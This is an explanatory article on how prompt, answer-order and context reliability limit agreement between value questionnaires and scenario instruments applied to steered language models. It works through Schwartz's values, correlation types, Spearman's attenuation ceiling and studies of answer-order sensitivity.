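# How prompt and context reliability limits agreement between value instruments for steered language models

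## Steered models, value instruments and what it means for two of them to agree

Researchers and developers can steer a large language model toward a set of values, for example to build an assistant that fits one user's priorities or to simulate survey respondents with different values. They test whether the steering worked with an instrument, which is a complete procedure for turning the model's outputs into value scores, including its items, answer format and scoring. The instrument is usually a questionnaire, but it can also be a set of dilemmas or ratings of the model's free text. Two instruments often give conflicting results for the same steered model. Some of this conflict is noise, because a model's score on either instrument can change with the wording of the prompt, the order of the answers or the preceding conversation.

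Suppose a researcher tells a model to answer as a person who values tradition. On a questionnaire, the model scores high on tradition because it rates portraits of religious, custom-minded people as very much like itself. The researcher then presents a dilemma in which a young woman can accept a good job abroad or stay for a ceremony her family has held every year for generations. The model advises her to take the job. The questionnaire and the dilemma may measure different things, since the model can agree that customs matter without giving anything up, while choosing the ceremony means giving up the job. Or at least one of the two results may be an accident of presentation, and the model might have favoured the ceremony if the options had been in the other order. The researcher cannot tell from one dilemma which explanation is right, and both may be.

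*Imperfectly Imperfect* (2026) reports a real split of this kind in simulated personas that are supposed to differ in how reflective they are. On a questionnaire about the enjoyment of hard thinking, the average for personas played by Claude Sonnet 4.6 came within 0.01 points of the human average under one style of prompt. On two short tests of reflection, every persona, including those specified as unreflective, scored four out of four in all four runs with that model. The prompt changed how the model described itself but not how it performed on the tests. Noise is a poor explanation for the split because the test scores did not vary at all, though disagreements about values are seldom this clear.

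### Steering by prompt, training and activation vector

The steering target is the value profile, persona or perspective that the researcher wants the model to express. The easiest way to set one is with a prompt. In *Do LLMs Have Consistent Values?*, Rozen, Bezalel and colleagues (2025) used a Value Anchor prompt, which consists of ordinary questionnaire instructions followed by "Answer as a person that is" and a short phrase for one value. The phrase for tradition is "following cultural family or religious practices". They took the phrases from a different questionnaire than the one the model filled in, so the prompt describes a value without repeating the items that measure it. Other prompts describe a whole person. *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* (2026) places one of 30 persona descriptions in the system prompt, the standing instructions that come before a conversation.

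Training changes the model's internal parameters, usually using many examples of the desired behaviour, so that the behaviour no longer depends on an instruction. *FATE-5* (2026), which trains models to express chosen degrees of the Big Five personality traits, uses separate questionnaires for training and evaluation. Otherwise, a model might score well only because it had learned the answers to those particular items.

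An activation vector is a list of numbers that researchers add to the model's internal state while it computes an answer. They commonly obtain it by recording that state while the model reads texts that express a value and texts that express the opposite, then taking the difference between the averages. Adding the vector doesn't change the prompt or the parameters.

### Schwartz's values and how questionnaires score them

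Most work on the values of language models borrows its list of values from one psychologist. Shalom Schwartz, in *Basic Human Values*, distinguishes ten, which he holds that people in all cultures recognise. In the summary by Kovač, Portelas and colleagues (2024), in *Stick to your Role!*, they are:

- self-direction: independent thought and action
- stimulation: excitement and novelty
- hedonism: pleasure for oneself
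- achievement: personal success by social standards
- power: status, and control over people and resources
- security: safety and stability
- conformity: restraint of impulses that would upset others or break norms
- tradition: respect for the customs and ideas of one's culture or religion
- benevolence: the welfare of the people one is close to
- universalism: tolerance and protection for all people and for nature

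The values form a circle. Neighbouring values, such as self-direction and stimulation, tend to go together in the same person, while opposite values, such as self-direction and conformity, conflict. A later version of the theory divides the circle into 19 narrower values.

Schwartz's *A Repository of Schwartz Value Instruments* presents four questionnaires. The oldest, the Schwartz Value Survey (SVS), is direct. Respondents rate 57 values, listed as nouns and adjectives, as guiding principles in their lives, from −1 (opposed to my values) to 7 (of supreme importance). The Portrait Values Questionnaire (PVQ) is indirect. Each item describes what matters to a person, and respondents choose one of six answers, from "not like me at all" to "very much like me". The PVQ-40 covers the ten values with 40 portraits. The PVQ-RR covers 19 values with 57 portraits, three for each value, and Schwartz's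 manual, *Coding and analyzing PVQ-RR data* (2016), explains how to combine the 19 into the earlier ten. Ye, Jin and colleagues' review *Large language model psychometrics* (2025) names the SVS and the PVQ as the usual tools for applying Schwartz's theory to language models.

To score a value, the researcher averages the ratings of its items, then subtracts the respondent's average over all items. Suppose a model rates the three tradition portraits of the PVQ-RR 6, 5 and 6, an average of 5.67, and its average over all 57 portraits is 4.20. Its centred tradition score is then +1.47. A model that rated every portrait 5.67 would score zero on tradition, which is the right result in this theory because it is concerned with how much a person values one thing relative to another.

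Each score is based on very few items. In the 21-item version documented by the German social-science institute GESIS, only items 9 and 20 measure tradition, so a two-point change in one answer moves the uncentred score by a full point.

Value Anchor prompts do steer models, as measured by the PVQ-RR. Rozen and colleagues tested six models and found that the anchored value scored highest on average. Scores fell with distance from the anchor around Schwartz's circle, following a smooth wave for every model except Gemma 2 9B. Prompting a model only with tradition also raised its ratings for neighbouring values and lowered them for opposed ones.

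### Scenario choices and free text

A scenario instrument describes a situation and offers a fixed set of actions. Zhang, Tan and colleagues (2026) built one with 30 situations in *Evaluating Persona Consistency in LLM User Simulators Without External Reference Annotations*. Every action has a score from 1 to 5, set when the item was written, so scoring a response only requires looking up the chosen action. Their instrument measures six personality traits, such as assertiveness, but the same procedure works for values such as tradition or power. Some designs also prevent evasive answers. The prompts in *Probing the Structure and Dynamics of LLM Value Expression through Value Conflicts* (2026) require an immediate, binding choice between two options and forbid compromise. This yields a clear score, but it excludes the hedged answer that a model might well give in ordinary use.

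A scenario and a survey question about the same value may not measure the same thing, even in people. *Scenario-based Probing and Steering Cultural Values in Large Language Models* (2026) tested this with 65 Vietnamese respondents, pairing questions from the World Values Survey with matching dilemmas. At least one statistical test found a significant relation between the two sets of answers for six of the ten topics, and none did for the other four. A sample of 65 could easily miss a real but modest relation, so these results don't prove that the four scenarios fail to measure the intended values. Still, human evidence this thin gives no reason to expect perfect agreement from models on such pairs of items.

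Free-text responses are now usually rated by another language model. In the value-conflict study, GPT-4o reads a response and gives two scores for each of Schwartz's ten values: how closely the response resembles the words of someone who holds the value strongly, and how favourable an attitude it expresses towards that value. Such a judge can make errors. Zhang and colleagues, who also scored answers to 18 open questions, had the judge rate each answer three times and took the mean.

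*Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles* (2026) checked its model rater against 3,060 human ratings of responses to 95 scenarios. The human raters scored the targeted values 0.19 points higher in steered responses than in unsteered ones, a small but statistically significant difference, and the model's ratings tracked theirs. People agree only moderately with each other on which values a text expresses, so the model has no error-free standard to match.

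### Rank-order agreement and profile agreement

Two instruments can agree in two senses. Rank-order agreement is the correlation, across steering targets, between the two instruments' scores for one value. Kovač and colleagues illustrate this sense by asking whether Jack always values tradition more than Jane does. Profile agreement is the correlation, across values, between the two instruments' profiles of one target. Kovač and colleagues illustrate it by asking whether Jack always values tradition more than benevolence. They compare one questionnaire across conversations, but the same calculations work for two instruments. A correlation runs from −1 (exactly opposed) through 0 (unrelated) to 1 (perfectly aligned).

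The invented scores below are on a scale from 1 to 6. Each cell lists the questionnaire score, then the scenario score.

| Steering target | Tradition | Benevolence | Power | Profile agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prizes tradition | 3.4 / 2.6 | 5.0 / 5.2 | 1.5 / 1.7 | 0.95 |
| Prizes benevolence | 3.0 / 3.0 | 5.4 / 4.8 | 1.1 / 1.5 | 1.00 |
| Prizes power | 2.6 / 3.4 | 4.6 / 5.0 | 1.9 / 1.3 | 0.94 |
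| Rank-order agreement | −1.00 | −0.50 | −0.50 | |

The instruments agree almost perfectly when compared along the rows but contradict each other when compared down the columns. On the questionnaire, each target scores highest on the value it is supposed to prioritize. In the scenarios, however, the tradition target scores lowest on tradition and the power target scores lowest on power.

Profile agreement is high in every row because all three targets share one profile, with benevolence near 5, tradition near 3 and power near 1.5. Both instruments pick up this shared profile, which dominates every row because it is much larger than the differences between targets. The tradition target's questionnaire profile correlates better with the *power* target's scenario profile (1.00, after rounding) than with its own (0.95). When the average profile is subtracted from each instrument's scores, the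 three profile agreements fall to −1.00, −0.87 and −0.76.

Real value data follow this pattern. Schwartz's *An Overview of the Schwartz Theory of Basic Values* (2012) reports that most societal groups rank the values in a similar order, and steered models show a similar order too. When Rozen and colleagues averaged the scores over all their Value Anchor prompts, the resulting order correlated with the human one at between 0.75 and 0.85. For GPT-4 at temperature zero, the centred averages were +1.18 for caring benevolence, −0.98 for tradition and −2.14 for power over people, so an anchor on tradition has to raise a score that starts below the model's average.

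Kovač and colleagues had one model, Mixtral-8x7B-Instruct, play 60 characters from Tolkien's books. As the conversation before the questionnaire grew longer, the characters' profiles drifted toward the profile the model shows when it plays no character. Rank-order agreement between conversations fell, but profile agreement stayed high, so anyone who looked only at profile agreement would have concluded that the personas were stable.

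It is useful to check whether a steered model matches its own target better than it matches other targets. For 75 public figures and fictional characters, Zhang and colleagues found profile agreement between self-report and behaviour of 0.74 to 0.92, depending on how they described the persona to the model. Rank-order agreement was also high, at 0.80 for scenario choices and 0.71 for free text, so a profile shared by all the personas cannot fully explain the agreement. Yet when they tried to identify each persona by matching its scenario profile to the 75 self-reports, the right one came first only 15% of the time, compared with 1.3% by chance. The profiles did carry some information about individual personas, but with only six scores each, many were too similar or too noisily measured to distinguish.

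Both kinds of agreement are measured by correlation, which is unaffected by a shift that raises or lowers all the scores equally, or by a change in their spread. When Zhang and colleagues switched to a stricter coefficient that penalises both changes, the figure for free text fell from 0.71 to 0.59. Centring subtracts the same number from all of a target's values, so it leaves profile agreement unchanged, but it can reorder the targets on any single value and so alter the other kind of agreement.

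### Kinds of reliability

Reliability is the share of the variance in scores that would reappear if the researcher repeated the measurement under conditions meant to be equivalent. If an instrument's reliability is 0.8, four fifths of the variance among steering targets is repeatable and one fifth is noise. The Claude personas would presumably get perfect test scores again, but their scores have no variance, so the test's reliability for them is undefined.

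Researchers choose which conditions to treat as equivalent, and each choice gives a different kind of reliability. The simplest kind compares repeated runs of the same prompt, each in a fresh session. Lin (2026), in *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology*, suggests between 5 and 100 runs, or as many as are needed to estimate the mean to a chosen precision. A second kind compares equivalent forms, where a form is one wording and answer order of the instrument. If scores change when "(A)" is replaced by "1.", they partly reflect the instrument's formatting.

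The context, which is the text before the instrument's questions, can also vary. Kovač and colleagues had the model chat about chess, grammar or a joke before it answered the PVQ. They point out that some effects of context are not error, since an instruction to play Gandalf should change the answers. Reliability across contexts is meaningful only for contexts that should not affect the target's values.

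Finally, internal consistency is the degree to which items meant to measure the same value receive similar answers within one administration. The models that Rozen and colleagues tested often lacked it when given a bare prompt with no steering. High consistency can also be misleading, because, as Lin warns, a model may be making its answers fit together instead of answering each item on its merits. That risk is greater when all 57 portraits appear in a single prompt, as in the main experiments of Rozen and colleagues, than when each item gets its own copy of the conversation, as in those of Kovač and colleagues.

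Researchers often set the temperature to zero and take the identical answers that follow as a sign of reliability. Temperature controls how much chance enters the choice of each next word. At zero the program always takes the most probable one, a procedure called greedy decoding, so in principle the same prompt always yields the same answer. (In practice, Lin notes, rounding differences in the computation and unannounced model updates can still change it.)

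Suppose that on one tradition item a steered model assigns a probability of 0.41 to "like me", worth 5 points, and 0.39 to "a little like me", worth 3. A harmless rewording moves 0.03 of probability from the first answer to the second. If answers were drawn at random according to these probabilities, the average score would fall by 0.06 points. At temperature zero, the answer changes to "a little like me" and the score falls by 2. A hundred runs at temperature zero would all return 5 with the original wording and 3 with the new one, so a score can be perfectly repeatable and still depend on which wording the researcher happened to use.

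Such a drop would not reduce rank-order agreement if it were the same for every target. Agreement falls when the rewording interacts with the target, for example by lowering the tradition target's score but not the power target's, and so changing their order. Repeating one form of a questionnaire cannot reveal this interaction. Zhang and colleagues gave their questionnaire five times to each persona, at low temperatures and with the items shuffled, and 61% of the 9,000 resulting trait scores were identical in all five rounds. The scores were impressively stable, but the items were worded the same way each time.

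Two different instruments never share a form, and a dilemma also surrounds its question with far more text than a questionnaire item does. The correlation to expect between two instruments therefore depends on how reliable each is across forms and contexts. A model that always gives the same answer to the same prompt may still answer inconsistently when the form or the context changes.

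## Why noise in each instrument limits how far two can agree

The correlation between two instruments depends on how closely the things they measure are related and on how noisy each instrument is. Charles Spearman separated these two influences in *The Proof and Measurement of Association between Two Things* (1904). According to Revelle's *Charles Spearman* (2014), earlier researchers had looked for correlations between simple mental tests and ratings of intelligence and found none. Spearman concluded that such low correlations reflected poor measurement more than a weak underlying relationship. Noisy measurement could also explain a low correlation between a steered model's responses to a questionnaire and its responses to dilemmas.

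### Deriving the ceiling

Take 50 steering targets, each with a tradition score from a questionnaire (X) and another from a set of dilemmas (Y). Each score is a true value plus an error:

X = T + E

Y = U + F

T is the average questionnaire score a target would get over all the forms and contexts that the researcher regards as equivalent. E is the difference between the score from one administration and that average. U and F are the corresponding quantities for the dilemmas. T is "true" only in the sense that it is a long-run average on one questionnaire. T and U can differ, for example if a model endorses customs when asked about them but abandons them when following them has a downside.

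The derivation requires errors that are unrelated to the true values and to each other. The variance of X is then the variance of T plus the variance of E, and the reliability of X is the variance of T divided by the variance of X. To get the correlation, start from the covariance, which is the average product of the two scores' deviations from their means. Multiplying out gives four terms:

cov(X, Y) = cov(T, U) + cov(T, F) + cov(E, U) + cov(E, F)

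The last three are zero under the assumption, so noise adds nothing to the covariance. It does spread the scores out. A correlation is the covariance divided by the product of the two standard deviations, so noise leaves the top of the fraction alone and enlarges the bottom. The standard deviation of T is that of X times the square root of X's reliability, and the same goes for U and Y. Substituting these gives Spearman's result:

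observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of X × reliability of Y)

If T and U each have a variance of 1.0 and their covariance is 0.8, the true correlation between them is 0.8. An error variance of 0.5 on each instrument raises both observed variances to 1.5, and the observed correlation falls to 0.8 / 1.5, or 0.53. This shrinking toward zero is called attenuation. *Estimating correlations across tasks in experimental psychology* illustrates it with 200 hypothetical people whose true scores on two tasks correlate at 0.71. Adding error lowers the correlation to 0.41.

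Testing 500 steering targets instead of 50 would let the researcher estimate the 0.53 more precisely, but it would not move the estimate toward 0.8. An old textbook, *An Introduction to the theory of statistics*, includes this warning, and Saccenti, Hendriks and Smilde (2020) make the same point about modern laboratory data in *Corruption of the Pearson correlation coefficient by measurement error*.

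The true correlation between two instruments cannot exceed 1, so the highest observed correlation to expect is the square root of the product of their reliabilities, called the reliability ceiling. For a questionnaire with a reliability of 0.9 and a set of dilemmas with a reliability of 0.4, the ceiling is √0.36, or 0.60. An observed correlation of 0.55 between those two would indicate close to perfect agreement, but between two instruments with reliabilities of 0.95 it would indicate real disagreement. When both instruments have the same reliability, the ceiling equals that reliability, so two instruments at 0.43 can be expected to correlate at 0.43 at most. Someone who observed a correlation of 0.40 between them might well conclude that they measure different things, even though the implied true correlation is 0.93.

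The ceiling applies to the expected correlation, so a single sample can exceed it by chance. With 30 steering targets and an expected correlation of 0.43, about 95% of samples would give a correlation between 0.08 and 0.68. The ceiling is also inaccurate if the reliability estimates used to calculate it are inaccurate. *Reliability of individual differences in distractor suppression driven by statistical learning* estimates a retest reliability of 0.26 for a measure of human attention and calculates that it could correlate at no more than 0.42 with another task whose reliability is 0.68. When outliers are removed, the reliability estimate drops to 0.02 and the ceiling to 0.12. Dividing an observed correlation by the ceiling gives an estimate of the true correlation, but in small samples the result can be above 1, which is impossible for a correlation.

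### Averaging several forms

The obvious remedy is to give each instrument in several forms and average the scores. If the errors on different forms are independent, averaging K forms leaves the variance of the true values as it was and divides the error variance by K. Spearman and William Brown independently published the resulting formula in 1910:

reliability of the average = K × r / (1 + (K − 1) × r)

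Here r is the reliability of one form. For an instrument at 0.43, averaging four forms gives 0.75 and averaging ten gives 0.88.

The extra forms should go to the weaker instrument. In the pair with reliabilities of 0.9 and 0.4, using four forms of the weaker instrument raises its reliability to 0.73 and the ceiling on agreement from 0.60 to 0.81. Using four forms of the stronger one instead raises the ceiling only to 0.62.

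Li and Ni (2026), in *Measured or Real?*, measured how much averaging helps with unsteered language models. They gave open models multiple-choice questions under 32 prompt configurations, which varied the wording of the instructions, the order of the options and whether the prompt included two solved examples. They scored how difficult each question was for each model, so they compared questions, whereas a study of steering would compare targets. On three sets of questions, difficulty scores from a single configuration had a reliability of at most 0.62. Averaging over all 32 raised reliability to at least 0.91 for every combination of model and question set that had started at 0.2 or higher.

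Averaging removes only the error that differs between administrations. Ten runs of one wording at temperature zero all have the same error, so averaging them doesn't remove it. Using four wordings after the same chat about chess averages out the effects of wording but not the effect of the chat.

### Why the same instruments agree less on weakly steered models

Reliability is the ratio of true variance to total variance, so it depends on the spread of the true values as well as the size of the error. Suppose a researcher steers a model strongly toward each of 50 targets, and the targets' true tradition scores have a variance of 1.0. With an error variance of 0.5, the reliability is 1.0 / 1.5, or 0.67. If the researcher halves the strength of the steering, so that each target lies half as far from the average, the true variance falls by a factor of four to 0.25. With the same error variance,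 the reliability is then 0.25 / 0.75, or 0.33.

The questionnaire and its error are the same for both groups of models. If the dilemmas have the same error variance as the questionnaire and the true correlation is 0.9 in both groups, the two instruments correlate at 0.60 on the strongly steered models and at 0.30 on the weakly steered ones. The lower correlation is therefore not evidence that weak steering changes what a model professes but not what it chooses. To get back to a reliability of 0.67 on the weakly steered models, the researcher would have to average four forms of each instrument.

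This calculation probably overestimates how far two instruments can agree under weak steering, because it assumes the error stays the same as steering weakens. A weakly steered model may be nearly undecided between two answers more often, which would make the error larger.

*The reliability paradox* (Hedge, Powell and Sumner, 2017) describes a related problem in psychology, in which cognitive tasks produce robust effects but do not reliably distinguish one person from another. The simulations in *Clarifying the reliability paradox* show how this happens. Greater variance between people raises reliability but makes a fixed average effect smaller relative to the total spread. Steering can have the same problem. An instruction that adds 1.5 points of tradition to each of 30 personas has a large, easily detected effect but does nothing to separate the personas from each other.

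An instrument's reliability depends on who is being measured, so a researcher can't look up one figure and reuse it. A figure from a human sample doesn't apply to 30 personas, nor does one from a set of saints and tyrants apply to a set of ordinary customers, who differ less from one another.

The same reasoning applies to profile agreement, where the relevant spread is across values. In the invented table in the previous section, the profile that all three targets share has a variance of about 3.1. With an error variance of 0.5, profile reliability would be 0.86. This helps explain how the profiles of Kovač and colleagues' Tolkien characters could stay similar across conversations while the characters changed rank on individual values.

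### Shifts, interactions and shared error

The invented tradition scores below, from three forms of one questionnaire, show how a common shift differs from an interaction.

| Steering target | Form A | Form B | Form C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prizes tradition | 5 | 4 | 3 |
| Prizes conformity | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| Prizes benevolence | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Prizes power | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Average | 3.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Correlation with form A | | 1.00 | 0.60 |

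Forms B and C both lower the average score by one point. Form B lowers every target's score by one point, a common shift that leaves the correlation at 1.00. Form C lowers the scores for the tradition and benevolence targets by two points and leaves the others unchanged. This interaction between form and target lowers the correlation to 0.60. Readers cannot tell the two effects apart if an experiment reports only how far a rewording moved the average score.

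A common shift still matters for other purposes. It can change whether a model scores above 3 on tradition. It also becomes noise if different targets answer different forms, because it then moves only some of the targets. And it can distort reliability estimates. The one-way intraclass correlation, a standard formula, ignores which form produced which score and counts a shift as error. It gives 0.74 for forms A and B, even though the targets have the same order and spacing on both. Li and Ni report score reliability using a two-way version, which separates common shifts from noise.

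The ceiling itself fails if the errors of the two instruments are related. Saccenti and colleagues give an example from the laboratory, where a mistake in preparing a blood or tissue sample affects everything that the chemist then measures in it. For a steered model, the equivalent might be one preceding conversation that pushes the questionnaire and the dilemmas in the same direction, or one judge model that misreads a persona's style in both. The term cov(E, F) is then no longer zero, and the formula gains a second part:

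observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of X × reliability of Y) + error correlation × √((1 − reliability of X) × (1 − reliability of Y))

Return to the two instruments at 0.43, with a true correlation of 0.9 and an error correlation of 0.3. The first part is 0.39 and the second is 0.17, so the expected correlation is 0.56, well above the supposed ceiling of 0.43. If the true values were entirely unrelated, the instruments would still correlate at 0.17. Noisy instruments are the most exposed, since they have the most error to share. (Errors can also be negatively related, in which case they lower the correlation further.)

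Error correlations of this size do occur. Li and Ni trained image classifiers and gave each training image two scores for how hard it was to learn. When both scores came from the same training run, their errors correlated at 0.28. In a simulation, an error correlation of 0.3 raised the estimated correlation between two such scores by 0.15. To remedy this, they took the two scores from different runs. Researchers can do much the same with a steered model by giving the questionnaire and the dilemmas in separate sessions, after different conversations.

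### Deciding what counts as error

Before doing any of these calculations, the researcher has to decide which differences between administrations are error. Li and Ni propose treating a condition as noise if the researcher does not name it in the reported result and its levels are interchangeable, meaning that any one could stand in for another. If the researcher names the condition in the result, it is part of the question, and each level needs its own analysis. This rule comes from generalizability theory, a branch of psychometrics, where the first kind of condition is a random facet and the second is a fixed facet. Li and Ni apply the rule before looking at the data, so that nobody can dismiss an inconvenient result as noise afterwards, and in doubtful cases they treat the condition as part of the question.

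The claim "this prompt makes the model value tradition" doesn't depend on any particular order of the answers, so variation caused by their order is noise. The same is true of small talk before the questionnaire, though presumably not of a long argument about religion. Whether the wording of the steering prompt is a source of error depends on the claim. If the claim is about one exact prompt, the wording is fixed. If the claim is that the model can be steered toward tradition, other phrasings would serve equally well, and a stray word such as "religious" in the chosen one may shift the questionnaire and dilemma results in the same direction, which is shared error.

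Reliability depends on which models the claim covers. Suppose tradition scores have a total variance of 2.0, with 1.0 from stable differences between targets, 0.4 from the particular ways in which one conversation changes particular targets, and 0.6 from everything else. For a claim about models that have just had that conversation, the 0.4 is part of the true value and the reliability is 1.4 / 2.0, or 0.70. For a claim about models after any small talk, the 0.4 is error and the reliability is 0.50. If the questionnaire and the dilemmas both have this make-up, and the conversation affects both in the same way, they will correlate at 0.70 when their stable parts agree perfectly. That is the ceiling for the narrow claim, but the ceiling for the broad claim is 0.50, so the remaining 0.20 is shared error.

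The reliability used in the formula must therefore match the claim. At temperature zero, repeated runs of one prompt would suggest a reliability near 1, and so a ceiling near 1, but that ceiling holds only for claims about that exact wording. Estimates based on internal consistency can also put the ceiling too high. Lin (2027), in *From Prompts to Constructs*, warns that training a model to be agreeable can raise its answers to many items together, which inflates the correlations between items and makes the questionnaire look more reliable than it is.

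Treating a condition that matters as noise can hide a result completely. Li and Ni compared the accuracy of unsteered models with and without two solved examples in the prompt. On the ARC-Easy questions, Llama-3.2-3B led Qwen2-1.5B by 3.8 percentage points without examples and trailed it by 16.6 points with them. Averaging the two settings puts Qwen 6.4 points ahead and hides the reversal. They found 16 such reversals among 270 comparisons of two models, and averaging produced a single winner in 15 of them. The opposite mistake, separating settings that agree, does less harm. In Li and Ni's simulations with stable rankings, separate analysis still reached the correct verdict for 89.5% of pairs, compared with nearly 100% for averaging.

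Even a named condition such as "with two examples" can be too coarse, because results can depend on where the examples appear. The Llama model did poorly on ARC-Easy with two examples, but its accuracy rose from 0.67 to 0.89 when Li and Ni presented the same examples as earlier turns of a chat.

### Personality scores recovered from life stories

*Stories of Your Life as Others* (Wigler, Tsfasman and Matej Hrkalovic, 2026), a study of steered models, shows how much choosing the right limit matters. It began with the scores of 290 people on the HEXACO-60, a 60-item questionnaire for six broad personality traits such as extraversion and honesty-humility. Claude Opus 4.6 turned each person's scores into a description of about 1,000 words. GPT-4.1, steered by that description, played the person in a 24-turn interview about their life. Claude Sonnet 4.6 then filled in the 60 items from the interview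 alone.

Across the 290 people, the scores recovered from the stories correlated with the original self-reports at 0.750 on average, ranging from 0.682 for conscientiousness to 0.825 for extraversion. Wigler and colleagues describe this as 85% of the human ceiling of 0.887, the median correlation between people's scores when they took the same HEXACO questionnaire twice, about 13 days apart. They recomputed that ceiling from the data of Henry, Thielmann and colleagues (2022), *Test-retest reliability of the HEXACO-100*.

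A retest correlation is a correlation between two noisy measurements. If each has a reliability of 0.887, the formula gives √(0.887 × 0.887) = 0.887. *Correcting for attenuation due to measurement error* (Moss, 2019) shows that a noisy measure correlates with its own true value at the square root of its reliability, which here is √0.887, or 0.94. The correlation with a perfect measure of each person's traits would therefore be higher than the supposed ceiling of 0.887, because only one of the two measures would contain error.

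The two limits, 0.887 and 0.94, suit different questions. Dividing 0.750 by 0.887 shows that the stories do 85% as well as asking people the same questions again two weeks later. Dividing 0.750 by 0.94 gives 0.80. This estimates the correlation between the story scores, with their own noise left in, and the people's true trait levels, but only if the errors in the self-reports did not influence the stories.

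The model that wrote the descriptions saw each person's answers to all 60 items, from the same sitting that later served as the standard of comparison. If someone misread an item and ticked 5 instead of 2, the slip went into the self-report and could also go into the description, the story and the recovered score. The slip is shared error if the question is about the person, but part of the steering target if the question is whether GPT-4.1 expressed the profile it was given. In the second case, a flawless procedure could reach agreement of 1.00.

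| What a flawless second measure would capture | What it is compared with | Highest correlation to expect |
|---|---|---|
| The first set of answers, slips included | A second set of answers two weeks later | 0.887 |
| The person's true trait levels | One set of answers | 0.94 |
| The first set of answers, slips included | The same set of answers | 1.00 |

The last row fits what Wigler and colleagues did, so as a test of steering, their correlation of 0.750 should be compared with 1.00. Part of the loss occurs before any story is written, since Sonnet's scores correlated with the self-reports at 0.882 when it scored the descriptions directly. Writing and reading the stories lowered the correlation by a further 0.13. Measuring how much the slips helped would require giving the 290 people the questionnaire again and comparing the stories with the new answers.

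The retest figure also comes from a different questionnaire and sample. Henry and colleagues obtained it from 416 people who took the 100-item version, which has 16 items per trait where the HEXACO-60 has 10. The Spearman–Brown formula also applies to shortened tests, and with K at 10/16 it predicts a reliability of about 0.83 for the short version. The limit on the short version's correlation with a noise-free measure of the traits would then be 0.91. This limit is rough because it assumes that the dropped items are typical of the rest and that the two samples are equally varied.

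A correlation also doesn't show whether one set of scores is shifted relative to the other. The descriptions scored about half a point higher, on a five-point scale, than the self-reports on honesty-humility. The correlation of 0.750 doesn't reflect that difference, which would matter to a researcher who wanted the simulated people to be as honest as the real ones.

Wigler and colleagues also compared the stories with real behaviour. For 248 of the participants, language models acting as judges rated ten features, such as warmth and vulnerability, in the generated stories and in recordings of the same people's three-minute conversations. The two sets of ratings had an average correlation of 0.18. Agreement between the judges was about 0.76 for the stories and 0.48 for the conversations. Treating these as reliabilities gives a ceiling of 0.61 on the correlation, more than three times the observed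 value, so disagreement between judges cannot be the main reason the correlation is low. But the ceiling does not account for how a person varies between conversations. Someone may be in an unusual mood during a short talk with one partner, and three judges rating the same talk will agree about the mood. Each of the 248 people had at least three conversations, so the data needed to estimate this variation already exist.

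## Experiments that reword the prompt or reorder the answers

Language models change their answers to survey questions after edits that make no difference to people. *Do LLMs exhibit human-like response biases?* (2023) found this in every model it tested. Even Llama 2 70B, the most human-like of them, changed its answers after such edits in tests of three of the five biases studied. Later experiments found the same with questionnaires about values. But few researchers designed these experiments to distinguish a shift common to all steering targets, which does not change the reliability ceiling, from an interaction between prompt form and steering target, which lowers it. Often the only clues are details that they reported for other reasons.

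### How answer order changes a choice

If a dilemma offers "A. Take the job abroad" and "B. Stay for the ceremony" and the model picks B, the choice may reflect a preference for the ceremony, for whichever option comes last, or for the letter B. A researcher can separate these explanations by swapping the two texts, moving each option together with its letter, and replacing the letters with numbers.

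In *Investigating Value-Reasoning Reliability in Small Large Language Models*, Du, Sun and colleagues (2025) made all three kinds of change to 1,613 two-option scenarios and gave them to four small unsteered models. A model that ignored layout would keep all its choices, while one that always picked the same slot would keep none when the texts changed places. When the texts changed places, Llama-3-8B kept 33% of its choices between values and 36% of its choices between actions. When the options changed order, it kept 52% and 45%. When only the labels changed, it kept about 87%. Du and colleagues conclude that it favours the second position, whatever the label.

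Other models choose one answer label more often than the rest. *GYROval* (Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2024 study by Zheng and colleagues that used a balanced sample of 1,000 multiple-choice questions. LLaMA-30B chose A 34.6% of the time and D only 15.8%, while GPT-3.5 leaned toward C. Removing the letters made GPT-3.5's choices much more even, but moving them to other positions had little effect. The preference differs between models, so researchers have to measure it in each one before they can correct for it.

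Either preference affects the answer most when the model is close to undecided. Suppose that coming second multiplies an option's odds by 1.6 and coming first divides them by 1.6. A target that favours the ceremony by 20 to 1 will favour it by 32 to 1 in one order and 12.5 to 1 in the other, so at temperature zero it chooses the ceremony both times. A target that favours the ceremony by 1.2 to 1 moves between 1.9 to 1 and 0.75 to 1, so its choice depends on the order. A uniform preference for a slot can therefore produce an interaction between target and order, with weakly steered targets the most likely to change their answers.

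### Why percentages of changed answers give no ceiling

Du and colleagues also gave their four models the PVQ-40, in its original form and with paraphrases, misspellings and altered answer options. Mistral-7B gave the same answer to each original item in all ten repeats, but it kept only 20.51% of its answers after the changes.

Still, reliability cannot be calculated from the 20.51%. Five steering targets might score 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 on tradition. If one rewording raises every score by a point, all the answers change, but the two forms correlate at 1.00. If another rewording swaps the highest and lowest targets' scores and leaves the other three unchanged, only 40% of the answers change, but the correlation is −0.60. To calculate a ceiling, a researcher needs each target's score on each form, because the percentage of changed answers doesn't measure the size of the changes or the spread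 between targets.

Percentages are also hard to compare between instruments. GLM4-9B changed its answer to every PVQ-40 item at least once in ten repeats but never changed a choice in the original scenarios. Du and colleagues suspect that this is partly because each questionnaire item has six options and each scenario has two. Random answers would match half the time with two equally likely options and a sixth of the time with six.

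A high percentage can be just as misleading. In *Pseudo-Deliberation in Language Models*, Rakshit, Zhang and Shen (2026) asked an unsteered GPT-4o-mini whether advice on various situations should encourage each of Schwartz's ten values, discourage it or stay neutral. The answers were 92.27% consistent across versions of the prompt, and they used a single version from then on. But a model that picked its answers at random, with a 96% chance of "encourage", would give matching answers 92% of the time, and its reliability would be zero. The actual answers were probably less lopsided than that, but we can't rule that out from the percentage alone.

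*The Generation Gap* (2024) is more informative because it reports how large the changes were. Eight versions of a prompt produced inconsistent answers to 56.3% of 249 questions from the World Values Survey. Yet on 95.5% of the questions, more than half the answers fell on the most common option or one next to it. The paper averages over the eight prompts to get the model's score. Averaging is a sensible remedy for small, scattered changes, but it can't show whether the changes would have reordered a set of steering targets.

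### Reversing the answers given to steered models

Evidence on answer order in steered models is scarcer but easier to interpret. *Beyond Marginal Distributions* (2026) gave survey questions to models steered toward demographic groups by either persona prompts or OpinionGPT's trained add-ons. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average answer was about 0.20 higher with the options in their original order than in reverse. It was higher in every subgroup, which suggests that the underlying model favours later options however it is steered.

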